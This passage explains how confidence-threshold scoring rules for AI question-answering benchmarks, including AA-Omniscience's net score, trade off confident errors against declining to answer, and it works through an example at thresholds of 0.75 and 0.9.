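The guessing model scores higher only when errors carry no penalty. At a threshold of 0.9, even the first model would have scored higher by declining every question, though a model that could identify its doubtful answers could still earn a positive score. The rule therefore rewards a model for estimating how likely it is to be right, as well as for knowing facts. The net score in AA-Omniscience uses the same points as a threshold of 0.5, so it rewards answering whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

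The rule also makes confidence easier to label. If the instructions tell the model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a program can treat every answer as a claim to at least that much confidence, without interpreting words such as "probably".

The rule can encourage confident errors. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. At a threshold of 0.75, it should answer them all. It can expect to get 80 right and 20 wrong, for a score of 20, while declining them all would score zero. By Kim and colleagues' definition, those 20 unhedged wrong answers are hallucinations. At a threshold of 0.9, the model should decline all 100 questions, which may be sensible if they are about drug doses but would make it useless in a pub quiz.
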